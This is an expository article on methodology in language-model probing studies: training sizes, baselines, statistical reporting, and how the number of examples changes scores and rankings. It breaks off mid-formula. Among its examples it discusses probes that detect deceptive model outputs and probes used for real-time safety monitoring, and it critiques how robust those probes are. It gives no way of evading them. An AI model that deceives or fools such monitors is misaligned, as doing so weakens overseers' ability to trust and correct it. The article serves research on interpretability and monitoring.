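# Dataset size and reporting in probing studies of language models

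## How a probing study reaches its claim

In a probing study, researchers run texts through a trained language model and record the numbers it computes internally. They then train a much smaller program, the probe, to use only those numbers to predict some property of each text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a request is harmful. If the probe predicts well on texts it wasn't trained on, the researchers conclude that the property is found in the model.

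Probing began in research on what language models learn about grammar and meaning. It is now also used in practice, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Both uses depend on labelled examples, and the number available varies enormously. Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels, while *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how models learn words, had 80 items. Studies with few examples tend to word their conclusions the same way as studies with many.

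### Activations, layers and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it receives, so the list at any layer is the original plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The numbers for one token at one layer are called activations, and how many there are is the model's width, written d.

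Past and present tense can seldom be told apart using just one of the d numbers, because individual numbers often respond to several unrelated things at once, and one property can involve many of them. A probe therefore combines all d numbers, giving each a weight. Fitting the probe does not change the probed model, which older papers call the encoder.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. The name came a year later, when Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit so badly that its results would be meaningless. In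 *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) then built ten standard tasks for sentence vectors, including one on tense, each with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. They studied recurrent and convolutional networks, which transformers have since displaced.

### One study from start to finish

Take an invented study, with invented numbers, of past tense in layer 8 of a language model of width 768.

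The researcher first defines the property precisely, for example as whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or the present tense. She then collects 1,000 sentences, half of each kind, and labels them 1 for past and 0 for present. Hand labelling is slow, so larger studies often use software instead. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by something beyond the sentences' probability. They sampled 50,000 ordinary sentences and automatically inserted, deleted or shuffled words to make ungrammatical counterparts. A language model checked 5,000 of the pairs and classified 93.72% of the altered sentences as ungrammatical, so a few per cent of the labels were probably wrong.

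Next she runs every sentence through the model and stores the model's activations at layer 8. Each token has its own vector, so she has to choose one or combine them. Wang and colleagues took the last token, usually a punctuation mark, while *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages over the whole text. The invented study uses the last token.

She now sets aside m = 200 sentences as the test set and keeps n = 800 for training. A careless split can ruin the study, because a probe can label near-copies of its training sentences correctly just by memorizing the originals. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target verb form in their tense task occurred on both sides of the split. Many researchers also hold out a third portion, the development set, for choosing the layer and other settings.

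The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h₁ to h₇₆₈ are the activations for one sentence, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probability, according to the probe, that the sentence is in the past tense. Fitting means finding the 769 adjustable numbers that make the cross-entropy loss on the training sentences as small as possible:

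loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label and the sum runs over the n sentences. For any one sentence only one of the two terms survives, namely minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, an even guess costs 0.69, and a confident mistake that leaves the right answer only 0.01 costs 4.6. Researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting its training examples too closely.

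Researchers then score the probe. Accuracy is the share of test sentences that the probe gets right when it answers "past" for every p above one half. In the invented study, the probe gets 174 of 200 right, which is 87%. A second common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen past-tense sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen present-tense one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

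AUROC needs no cut-off and is hard to inflate with imbalanced data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from one run of a model into another would recover the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying recovered it in 17% of cases on average, so a probe that always answered "no" would reach about 83% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5. Cross-entropy loss on the test set can also serve as a score, and it is the only one of the three that reflects how confident the probe was in its mistakes.

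The last step is to state the probing claim, for example that past tense is found in layer 8. Published claims vary in strength. Conneau and colleagues wrote that a successful tense classifier shows that the network stores "readable tense information", while Wang and colleagues concluded that models capture grammaticality "to an extent". Barez and colleagues would accept the claim that the property is decodable from the activations, but not the inference that the model uses it, or the inference from a low score that the property is absent. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a high score does not establish how much the property shapes the activations as a whole.

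### Four verdicts behind one phrase

Even the modest reading of a probing result, that the property is decodable, depends on what the probe's score is compared with. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" Papers use at least four different comparisons to support the claim that X is found in Y.

The weakest claim is that the probe scores above chance. With two equally common tenses, chance is 50%, and 87% is far above it. Chance can be harder to determine. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe has to name one of 25 possible items, so blind guessing succeeds 4% of the time. But in one version of the task only eight of the 25 occur in the text, and guessing among those succeeds 12.5% of the time. A probe that scored 10% would be above the first level but below the second. The study reports both levels and uses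 the stricter kind as its main reference.

A more demanding verdict is that the probe beats a baseline, meaning a score obtained by some simpler route. For tense, Conneau and colleagues published a whole ladder of them:

| What the tense classifier had to work with | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority guess) | 50.0% |
| Which words occur in the sentence | 77.7% |
| Average of ready-made word vectors | 89.1% |
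| A recurrent network with random weights | 89.2% |
| The same network after training on English–German translation | 90.5% |

A probe can often predict the main verb's tense from the words alone, because the main verb usually shares the most common tense in its sentence, as it did in 95.2% of the test sentences. On these data, a score of 87% would be well above the word baseline but below the score from averaging word vectors, which involves no sentence model. The problem shown by the row for random weights has persisted since 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, like several other methods, can produce plausible findings on networks that have learned nothing.

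Researchers largely decide for themselves which baseline a probe must beat and by how much. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) supports the claim in its title with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier given only the prompt's length. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* locates the onset of a property at the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.6, and on one of its datasets it also requires a ten-point margin over a classifier given only the words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for grammatical inflection, such as past tense, and for word identity. Accuracy was high for both in the early layers, but only inflection stayed well above a control with randomly assigned labels, so the control supports only one of the two findings that accuracy alone would suggest.

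Other papers mean that X is easier to find in Y than somewhere else, such as in a rival model or another layer. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which made dataset size a problem in its own right, defines terms for such claims. A probing configuration consists of a task, a probed model (with the layer) and a probe. A comparison pairs two configurations that have the same task and normally differ in either the model or the probe, but not both, so that a difference in scores can be traced to one of them. That difference is called the gap. If the same kind of probe gets 84% at layer 4 in the invented study, the gap is three points, or six sentences out of 200. "Past tense is found in layer 8" and "past tense is easier to read from layer 8 than from layer 4" both rest on the same 87%, but the second claim has much weaker support because it depends on those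 six sentences.

Statistical significance, finally, concerns whether luck could have produced a result. It always applies to one of the other comparisons, and a paper that reports a "significant" result without naming the comparison leaves out essential information. Guessing on 200 balanced sentences yields about 100 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about seven, so luck is not a plausible explanation for 174. A difference of six sentences between two layers might be luck. Small datasets can be enough when the contrast is large, but not when it is slight. The probes in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* recovered learned pairings of nouns and shapes with 99.2% accuracy from 80 items, against 11.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for traces of the path a model had decided against and got 52.1% accuracy, where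 guessing gives 50%. Although above chance, this is hardly any evidence of such traces, because the p-value was 0.18, meaning that a result at least this good would turn up about 18% of the time if there were nothing to find.

All four verdicts can apply to a single probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave a model physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and trained a probe to predict whether changing that detail would shake the model's confidence in the right answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, where chance is 0.5, and beat a classifier that used the words of the problem, which reached 0.651. The best result came from layer 18 of the model's 28 layers. But a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, and with 135 groups of problems, the 95% confidence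 interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141. (Such an interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time.) The data are therefore compatible with the probe being clearly better or clearly worse than this classifier. The paper correctly calls the two on a par, whereas a less careful one might have reported only the comparison with words.

### The task and the dataset that stands in for it

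Every step so far uses a particular set of examples, but researchers almost never mention it when they state a probing claim. Belinkov distinguishes the task a researcher wants to know about from the finite dataset used to represent it. In the invented study, the task is to tell past from present tense in English sentences generally, and the dataset is 1,000 sentences that somebody happened to collect. In Belinkov's notation, the probe's performance depends on the probe, the probed model, the data that model was trained on, and the probing dataset. A different thousand sentences, or five thousand, could give a score other than 87% with the same model and kind of probe.

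The labels that stand in for a linguistic property can also be wrong, and the score doesn't show it. Conneau and colleagues took their tense labels from an automatic parser, and when one of them checked 200 test sentences by hand, 85% of the labels were correct. Yet a classifier using their translation-trained network agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. If the 85% is about right, the classifier must sometimes have matched the parser's mistakes, which are errors in the dataset unrelated to tense.

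Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset, including its size and composition, had not been well studied. The question is still not part of routine good practice. The six methodological standards that close Barez and colleagues' 2026 discussion of probing include random-label controls, simple probes, and a check that findings hold across random seeds and data splits, but no standard for the number of examples.

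## How large probing datasets are and what papers report about them

Without a standard for the number of examples, researchers have mostly used as many as they could get, and for some properties that is far more than for others. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Zhu and colleagues listed the sizes of six collections of datasets that were then in common use:

| Collection | What it tests | Size |
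|---|---|---|
| SentEval | Tense, word order and other sentence properties | 120,000 sentences per task |
| Universal Dependencies | Parts of speech in six languages | 3,000 (Marathi) to 128,000 (Finnish) training words |
| BLiMP | Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 2,000 to 9,000 pairs per phenomenon |
| oLMpics | Comparison, negation and other reasoning | 1,004 to 5,317 training and 280 to 599 test examples |
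| LAMA | Factual and commonsense knowledge | 305 to 20,006 examples |
| CAT | Commonsense | 183 to 2,021 examples |

A SentEval task has more than 600 times as many examples as the smallest dataset in the list, but an example is a sentence in SentEval, a word in Universal Dependencies and a pair of sentences in BLiMP. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so 128,000 Finnish words provide less independent evidence than 128,000 separate sentences would. Some of the figures cover only the training portion, while others cover the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues give two sizes for the tense task, 120,000 sentences in total in the appendix and 120,000 for each of its two classes in the main text. The appendix must be right, because its figure matches the size of the task as Conneau and colleagues built it.

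Zhu and colleagues judged that most of the classification datasets were more than large enough to compare models as different as BERT, an early transformer, and InferSent, an older recurrent network. They may still be too small to compare models that are more alike.

### What determines the size

The largest datasets have labels that cost almost nothing to produce. Software labelled the SentEval sentences, and Wang and colleagues made their ungrammatical sentences by corrupting ordinary ones. They used sentences that people had judged only for testing, because such collections are small and expensive and they feared that a probe trained on them would overfit.

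When people have to label the data, a dataset's size depends on who has paid for the labelling. Marathi has tens of millions of speakers, but the Marathi part of Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts, had only about 3,000 training words and 448 test words.

Templates are a third source of examples. BLiMP uses rules to generate sentence pairs, with 1,000 pairs per dataset. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, generated equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", half of them wrong, and used 1,000 for each level of difficulty. A generator like theirs could produce many more, so the size was a choice, and checking whether a larger set changes the result would take little work.

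Many recent studies probe for the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to answer correctly. Each label requires running the model and checking its answer, and the number of problems in the benchmark limits the size of the dataset. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per problem from their smaller models but five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because of the compute required.

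A dataset can also have too few useful examples because the model rarely does what the probe is meant to detect. For a probe that separates two classes, the size of the smaller class can matter more than the total. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports a model that attempted 444 programming tasks and failed 266 of them at first. The study was also meant to test whether activations predict a successful second attempt, but the model repaired only 14 programs on its second attempt and six more on later ones. Fourteen examples are too few to estimate a direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so the paper makes no claim about whether repairs are predictable. It distinguishes unusually clearly between having too little data and finding no signal.

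### Five recent designs

The table below lists five probing designs from 2026. Two concern grammaticality, by Wang and colleagues and by Li and Kim (2026, *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*). The other three concern truth, success at mathematics and coding, and code correctness. The sample is small and was hand-picked to cover different properties and dataset sizes. All five papers state how many examples they used, so the table can't show how often papers omit the number. Measuring that would take a systematic review, like the one behind the Holmes benchmark for linguistic probing.

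| Study | Training size (n) | Test size (m) | Width (d) | Layers and tokens | Repeats and intervals | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 80,000 | 2,412 to 134,000 (English) | 2,048 to 4,096 | Every layer; last token | One random seed; 95% intervals | Sentence probability |
| Li and Kim | 1,600 | 2,000 per BLiMP dataset | Varies (25 models) | Final layer; last token and two earlier places | 100 runs; significance test | Shuffled labels; sentence probability |
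| Poulis and colleagues | 700 to 1,400 | 300 to 600 | 2,304 to 4,096 | Every layer; last token | None stated | Chance; unrelated prompts |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 458 to 6,000 | 30 to 5,000 | Varies (7 models) | Every layer; several tokens at the end of the prompt | One test per selected probe | Question length; word frequencies |
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | 355 | 89 | 2,560 | Last 8 of 36 layers; last prompt token | 50 random splits; 95% interval | Prompt length |

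The training sets differ even more in size relative to the width of the activation vector. Wang and colleagues had about 20 training sentences for every number in the vector of their widest models, while the code study had one task for every seven numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training examples is uninformative. Researchers can also widen the vector by combining activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) joins the activations from three layers and four passes through the model into a vector of 24,576 numbers, then compresses it before fitting the probe, as the code study does.

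An interval in a paper may not cover the uncertainty readers have in mind. The code study's AUROC of 0.881 has an interval of ±0.008, which comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. Adding splits narrows such an interval under the usual formula, even without new tasks. The interval shows how little the average depends on how the tasks are split, but not how much the score would change with 444 other tasks.

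The best layer varied between splits. Layer 30 was best in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, and each of the eight layers was best at least twice. A paper that used only one split could easily have presented its best layer as the place where the model represents correctness.

The smallest test set in the table holds the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of them (93.3%), so the AUROC compares the successes with only two failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues average the AUROC over this and two much larger mathematics datasets, and the average falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as the reasoning setting goes from low to high. If all three datasets count equally, moving one of the two AIME failures from one end of the probe's ranking to the other would change the average by 0.17, more than the whole fall.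 Their better evidence comes from another set of 2,975 competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Longer reasoning therefore probably does make success harder to predict.

Unequal training sizes can also be confounded with the property under study. Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes for truth work well on simple facts and break down when the model has to compute. They trained on 1,116 statements for simple facts, 1,400 for counting tasks and 700 for arithmetic. The hardest arithmetic problems therefore had the fewest examples, although a weak signal needs more examples than a strong one. Training size can't explain everything, because the probe for counting over five cities reached an AUROC of only 0.82 with more examples than the almost perfect probe for simple facts. But a shortage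 of equations could explain part of the breakdown on arithmetic. The paper discusses statement length and non-linear encoding as limitations, but not training size.

The choice of baseline matters too. Two of these studies use problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The code study used only prompt length as a baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues got similar results from length but also tried word frequencies. For their three smaller coding models, the word-frequency baseline scored between 0.83 and 0.86, while the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.91. The models differ between the studies, so the figures don't transfer directly, but a 22-point lead over prompt length might shrink considerably against a word-frequency baseline.

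Other papers give the sizes of their data splits as percentages. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) splits its statements 80/20, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tests on the rest. To work out the number of examples from a percentage, the reader needs to know the total and what counts as one example. The ARC-Easy probes judge single answer options, so each question yields several examples, which aren't independent because they share the same question.

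Some researchers keep related trials together when they split their data. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) adds the activation pattern of one of nine sentences to a model's activations and trains a probe to identify the sentence. In one experiment, all trials with the same passage are on the same side of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* keeps answers to the same question together when it chooses its settings. For data like these, a paper would need to report the number of passages or questions as well as the number of trials. If the passage largely determines the result, a thousand trials on ten passages are closer to ten examples than to a thousand.

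### How papers word their claims

Several more papers help show how a claim's wording relates to the score behind it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) trained probes to recognize deceptive arguments written by models of different sizes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single probe can detect every kind of deception. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tests three models on four datasets, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) looks for positions and directions in space.

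| Study | Wording | Result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Models acquire "to some extent an implicit grammaticality distinction" | AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP |
| Li and Kim | "grammaticality is robustly encoded in sentence representations" | Success on 13.4% to 94.0% of datasets |
| Poulis and colleagues | Truth directions are "reliable primarily in factual recall cases" | Almost perfect on simple facts, 0.82 on counting over five cities |
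| Lugoloobi and colleagues | "LLMs internally encode estimates of their own success" | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | "a deeper signal than dataset-specific spurious features" | Probes trained on trivia also work on other knowledge questions |
| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | The title | Accuracy of at least 0.800 at the best layer |
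| Boxo and Yoo | Probes detect deception "with extremely high accuracy" | From chance in the smallest models to over 90% |
| Natarajan and colleagues | "deception detection is inherently heterogeneous" | AUROC gain of 0.032 with one probe, 0.108 with the best probe for each type |
| *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | "strong representational clarity" | R² of up to 0.40 |

None of these phrases includes the number of examples, and the strength of the wording is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. An R² of 0.40 means that the probe accounts for 40% of the variation in the positions, which another author might have called moderate. Wang and colleagues used the most cautious wording in the table, though they had the largest training set of the five designs above. Titles make the strongest claims. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats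 high performance by a linear probe as a sign that a model encodes space linearly, but what counts as high can depend on how many examples the probe had.

Counts of "directions" need particular caution because a small training set may inflate them. Boxo and Yoo found about 20 directions that encode deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction from the activations before training the next one. With few training examples, each probe's direction coincides only partly with the best one, so removing it leaves some of the signal, which the next probe can use. Even a single underlying direction could therefore produce a long list. To interpret the count, a reader would need to know the training size and whether the count changes with it.

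### Two tests for grammaticality

The two grammaticality studies reach similar conclusions, and both test on BLiMP, but they decide in different ways that grammaticality is found.

Li and Kim use a mass-mean probe, whose direction θ is the average activation of the grammatical sentences minus the average for the ungrammatical ones. After centring the activations, they classify a new sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ·x is positive. For each of 25 models, they built 100 probes, each from a random 1,600 of 4,066 sentences collected from linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested every probe on all 67 BLiMP datasets and compared the results with those of probes built from shuffled labels.

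A model succeeds on a dataset if the real probes are significantly more accurate than the shuffled ones, according to a t-test corrected for the number of tests, and their average accuracy is at least five percentage points higher. Li and Kim chose five points because the difference stayed between −2.62 and +1.65 points for probes read just before a sentence goes wrong, where there is nothing to detect. By this standard, Pythia-14m, the smallest model, succeeds on nine of the 67 datasets (13.4%) and Qwen3-14B on 63 (94.0%).

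The t-test hardly depends on the number of test sentences. Its sample consists of runs, and all the runs use the same sentences from a given BLiMP dataset. With enough runs, any consistent difference becomes significant, however small, so the five-point margin does most of the work. The margin itself is fixed, but the accuracy that has to clear it isn't, because with few sentences θ is a noisy estimate. In an idealized case, where the activations of the two classes form two equally large, spherical clouds, the expected accuracy is roughly

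accuracy ≈ Φ( (Δ/2) · Δ / √(Δ² + 4d/n) )

Here Δ is the distance between the centres of the clouds in standard deviations, d is the width, and n is the number of training sentences. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the boundary into a share of correct answers. If Δ is 0.4 and the width is 2,048, a probe trained on 1,600 sentences gets 51.4% right and fails. With 50,000 sentences from the same model, it gets 55.6% right and succeeds. Its accuracy cannot exceed 57.9%, however many sentences are used.

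Real activations aren't spherical, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. But given that mechanism, an unsuccessful dataset in Li and Kim's count may simply have needed more training sentences. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since all 25 had the same number of training sentences. Larger models also tend to be wider, which makes probing them harder according to the formula, yet they still did better. The choice of training sentences also affects the count. When Li and Kim built each probe from a single BLiMP dataset and tested it on 40 BLiMP datasets, success ranged from 7.81% for Pythia-14m to 94.38% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was now the best model.

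Wang and colleagues set no threshold. They ask whether the probe separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, adjusted for length. They report a 95% confidence interval for both scores. For OLMo-3-7B, the model with the narrowest lead on BLiMP, the intervals for AUROC are:

| Benchmark | Test sentences | Probe | Sentence probability |
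|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 134,000 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| CoLA | 10,657 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| SyntaxGym | 2,412 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.56 |

For this model, the intervals widen as the benchmarks get smaller, and they overlap on SyntaxGym, so these figures alone don't show whether the probe is better. For the other five models, the intervals don't overlap on any of the three benchmarks. More test sentences would narrow the intervals, but the intervals don't show how the results would change with a different or smaller training set, because each probe was trained on one synthetic dataset with one random seed.

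A larger training set makes both studies more likely to find grammaticality, because the probe usually improves with more examples while the baselines stay the same. Shuffled labels give about 50% accuracy however many sentences there are, and sentence probability requires no probe training.

The two standards can also give different results for the same model. Li and Kim conclude that all 25 models show some sensitivity to grammaticality. But on matched pairs of sentences, their probes did worse than sentence probability in small models, by up to 13.4 points, so those models would fail the standard of Wang and colleagues.

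Li and Kim note that their accuracies are generally lower than those of Wang and colleagues, and attribute this to their simpler probe and to using the final layer without looking for a better one. They don't mention that their probes were trained on about a fiftieth as many sentences. Refitting the probes of Wang and colleagues on 1,600 sentences would show how much of the difference comes from training set size.

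## How the number of training examples changes scores and rankings

Refitting a probe at several training sizes takes little extra work, because the researcher has to compute the activations only once. She draws random subsets of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labelled examples, fits a new probe to each, and scores all the probes on the same held-out examples. Plotting the loss against the training size gives what Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, call the loss-data curve. Its height at n is

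L(n) = E[ −log pₙ(y | h) ]

where pₙ(y | h) is the probability that a probe fitted on n examples gives to the correct label y of a new example with activations h. The average E runs over new examples and also over training sets of size n.

A study that uses one training size reports one point on the curve of probe loss against number of training examples. The curve usually starts near chance and falls towards a floor, the lowest loss that kind of probe can reach on those activations. A single score doesn't show whether the curve has levelled off or is still falling steeply.

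Whitney and colleagues point out that with unlimited examples and an unrestricted probe, the raw input always does at least as well as any layer, because a network can lose information about its input but cannot add any. A layer can only make a property easier to learn. That advantage shows up when the training examples or the probe are limited, so comparing layers only by the scores they would reach with unlimited examples can miss it.

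### Why two curves can cross

If one curve lay below the other at every n, the training size would affect the gap but never the ranking. Whitney and colleagues construct a case where the ranking changes. Each input x is a string of d zeros and ones. A fixed secret string s picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones there:

y = (x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x_d s_d) mod 2

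One representation of the input is a noisy copy of the label, a single digit that is wrong with probability α. The other is the raw string x.

Suppose α is 0.1 and d is 20. A probe that reads the noisy copy reaches 90% accuracy after very few training examples and can never do better. For a probe that reads the raw string, each training example gives an equation about s, and 20 independent equations determine s. The best possible accuracy on the raw string averages 50.05% with ten independent examples, 75% with 19, and 100% with 20. Thirty random examples include 20 independent ones more than 99.9% of the time. A study with 15 examples would therefore rank the noisy copy far above the raw string, while a study with 30 would rank it below.

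The raw string scores higher only if the probe can solve such equations. If s picks out two or more positions, a logistic regression would stay at chance on the raw string no matter how many training examples it had, because no weighted sum of the digits correlates with whether a count is odd. Whether and where two curves cross therefore depends on the probe as well as the representations.

The accuracy curves of linear probes can cross too, simply because one layer is wider than another. The idealized case of two spherical clouds, discussed above for Li and Kim's probe, gives an example. One layer has width 768 and classes 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the other has width 4,096 and classes 2 standard deviations apart. With 200 training examples, the narrower layer scores 61% and the wider one 59%. The curves cross at about 2,100 examples, and with 20,000 the wider layer leads by 82%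 to 77%.

Whitney and colleagues observed a similar reversal on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared probes on three representations of each image: its 784 raw pixels, 784 numbers from a hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, and eight numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. With 60 training images, the autoencoder probe had the lowest loss, 0.70 against 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for pixels. With 31,936 images it had the highest, 0.13 against 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for pixels. A probe can learn from eight numbers with few examples, but the compression had evidently discarded some of the information that distinguishes the digits.

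### Seven sentence encoders at six training sizes

Changes in ranking matter in practice if they occur at the dataset sizes researchers use. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) wanted to know how many examples they would need in languages with little annotated text. They began by testing English, where data are plentiful.

The researchers compared seven encoders. Three need no training: the average of a sentence's word vectors, a combination of their average, minimum and maximum, and a recurrent network with random weights. The other four were InferSent, QuickThought, LASER and BERT. The nine tasks included sentence length, the number of the subject, passive voice and subject-verb agreement. For each encoder and task, they trained four types of probe (logistic regression, a small neural network, naive Bayes and a random forest)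 on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences, and tested them on 10,000. This gives 1,512 combinations of encoder, task, probe and training size.

To measure stability, they asked whether two training sizes lead to similar scores for the seven encoders. For a probe type c and sizes s and t,

sim_c(s, t) = (1/9) Σᵢ ρ( cᵢ(s), cᵢ(t) )

where cᵢ(s) is the list of the encoders' seven scores on task i after training on s sentences, and ρ is the correlation between two such lists. The stability of a size is its average similarity to the six sizes. Correlations with a p-value above 0.2 counted as zero, which with seven encoders means roughly anything between −0.55 and 0.55.

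Across the four probe types, the least stable sizes were 2,000 and 100,000 training examples, and the most stable were 10,000 and 20,000. The standard size has been 100,000 since the work of Conneau and colleagues. For logistic regression, the similarity between two sizes averaged 0.81 but fell to 0.50 for the least similar pair. For naive Bayes, it averaged 0.67 and fell to 0.29.

Eger and colleagues then looked for the best combination of probe type and dataset size. For each task, they found the ranking of encoders that agreed best with the rankings from all 24 combinations. A combination's score was the sum of its rank correlations with these consensus rankings over nine tasks, counting only correlations of at least 0.75. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences came first by a small margin, with 7.6 out of a possible 9. Logistic regression with 20,000 scored 7.3, and a random forest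 with 100,000 scored 7.2.

A training size is stable in this sense if its rankings agree with those from the other settings chosen for the experiment. Four of the six sizes lie between 5,000 and 30,000. If the rankings simply drifted as the training size grew, the smallest and largest sizes would come out as the least stable even without any noise. The result is therefore not evidence that scores at 100,000 are unreliable, and those scores may well be closer to what a probe would show with unlimited data. Eger and colleagues themselves warn readers not to mistake their region of stability for a "region of truth". Their experiment does show that a different training size can noticeably change the ranking of the same encoders.

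They then used logistic regression and roughly 10,000 sentences for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. The encoders' results in these languages had little or no correlation with those in English. The researchers acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether a stable region found in English applies to other languages. Training size may have contributed to the mismatch. For Turkish, the task on the distance between subject and verb had only 1,642 sentences, fewer than the smallest and least stable size in the English experiment.

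Changing the training size can also change which probing results seem useful. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used probe accuracies to predict how well 25 models would do after further training on six language tasks. The models were five pretrained networks and deliberately damaged versions of them. Each model had 84 probe accuracies, one for each of seven probing tasks at each of 12 layers. The main experiment used 1,200 training examples per class, and a repeat used 400. With 400, the predictions became worse in 11 of 48 comparisons and better in five, while in the other 32 the change was within the estimated uncertainty. Predictions from the task of spotting an odd word in a sentence worsened most. On average, they reduced the prediction error relative to random features by 38% with 1,200 examples per class and by 10% with 400.

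For each language task, they also searched for the three probe accuracies that together gave the best prediction. Only two of the 18 selected at 1,200 examples per class were selected again at 400. The smaller sample may be the reason, but a fresh sample of 1,200 per class might also have changed the selection, because there are 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies from 84 and there were only 25 models to fit. The predictions from the best three were about as good as before, so their quality alone would not have revealed the change.

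### Description length

A score at one training-set size can mislead, so an obvious remedy is to use the whole curve of scores across sizes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. The message can be shorter when the activations predict the labels better and when it takes fewer examples to learn how they do so.

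In the version known as prequential or online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a trained probe at the beginning, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels transmitted so far, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. After each block they train a new probe on everything up to that point. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total is

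description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

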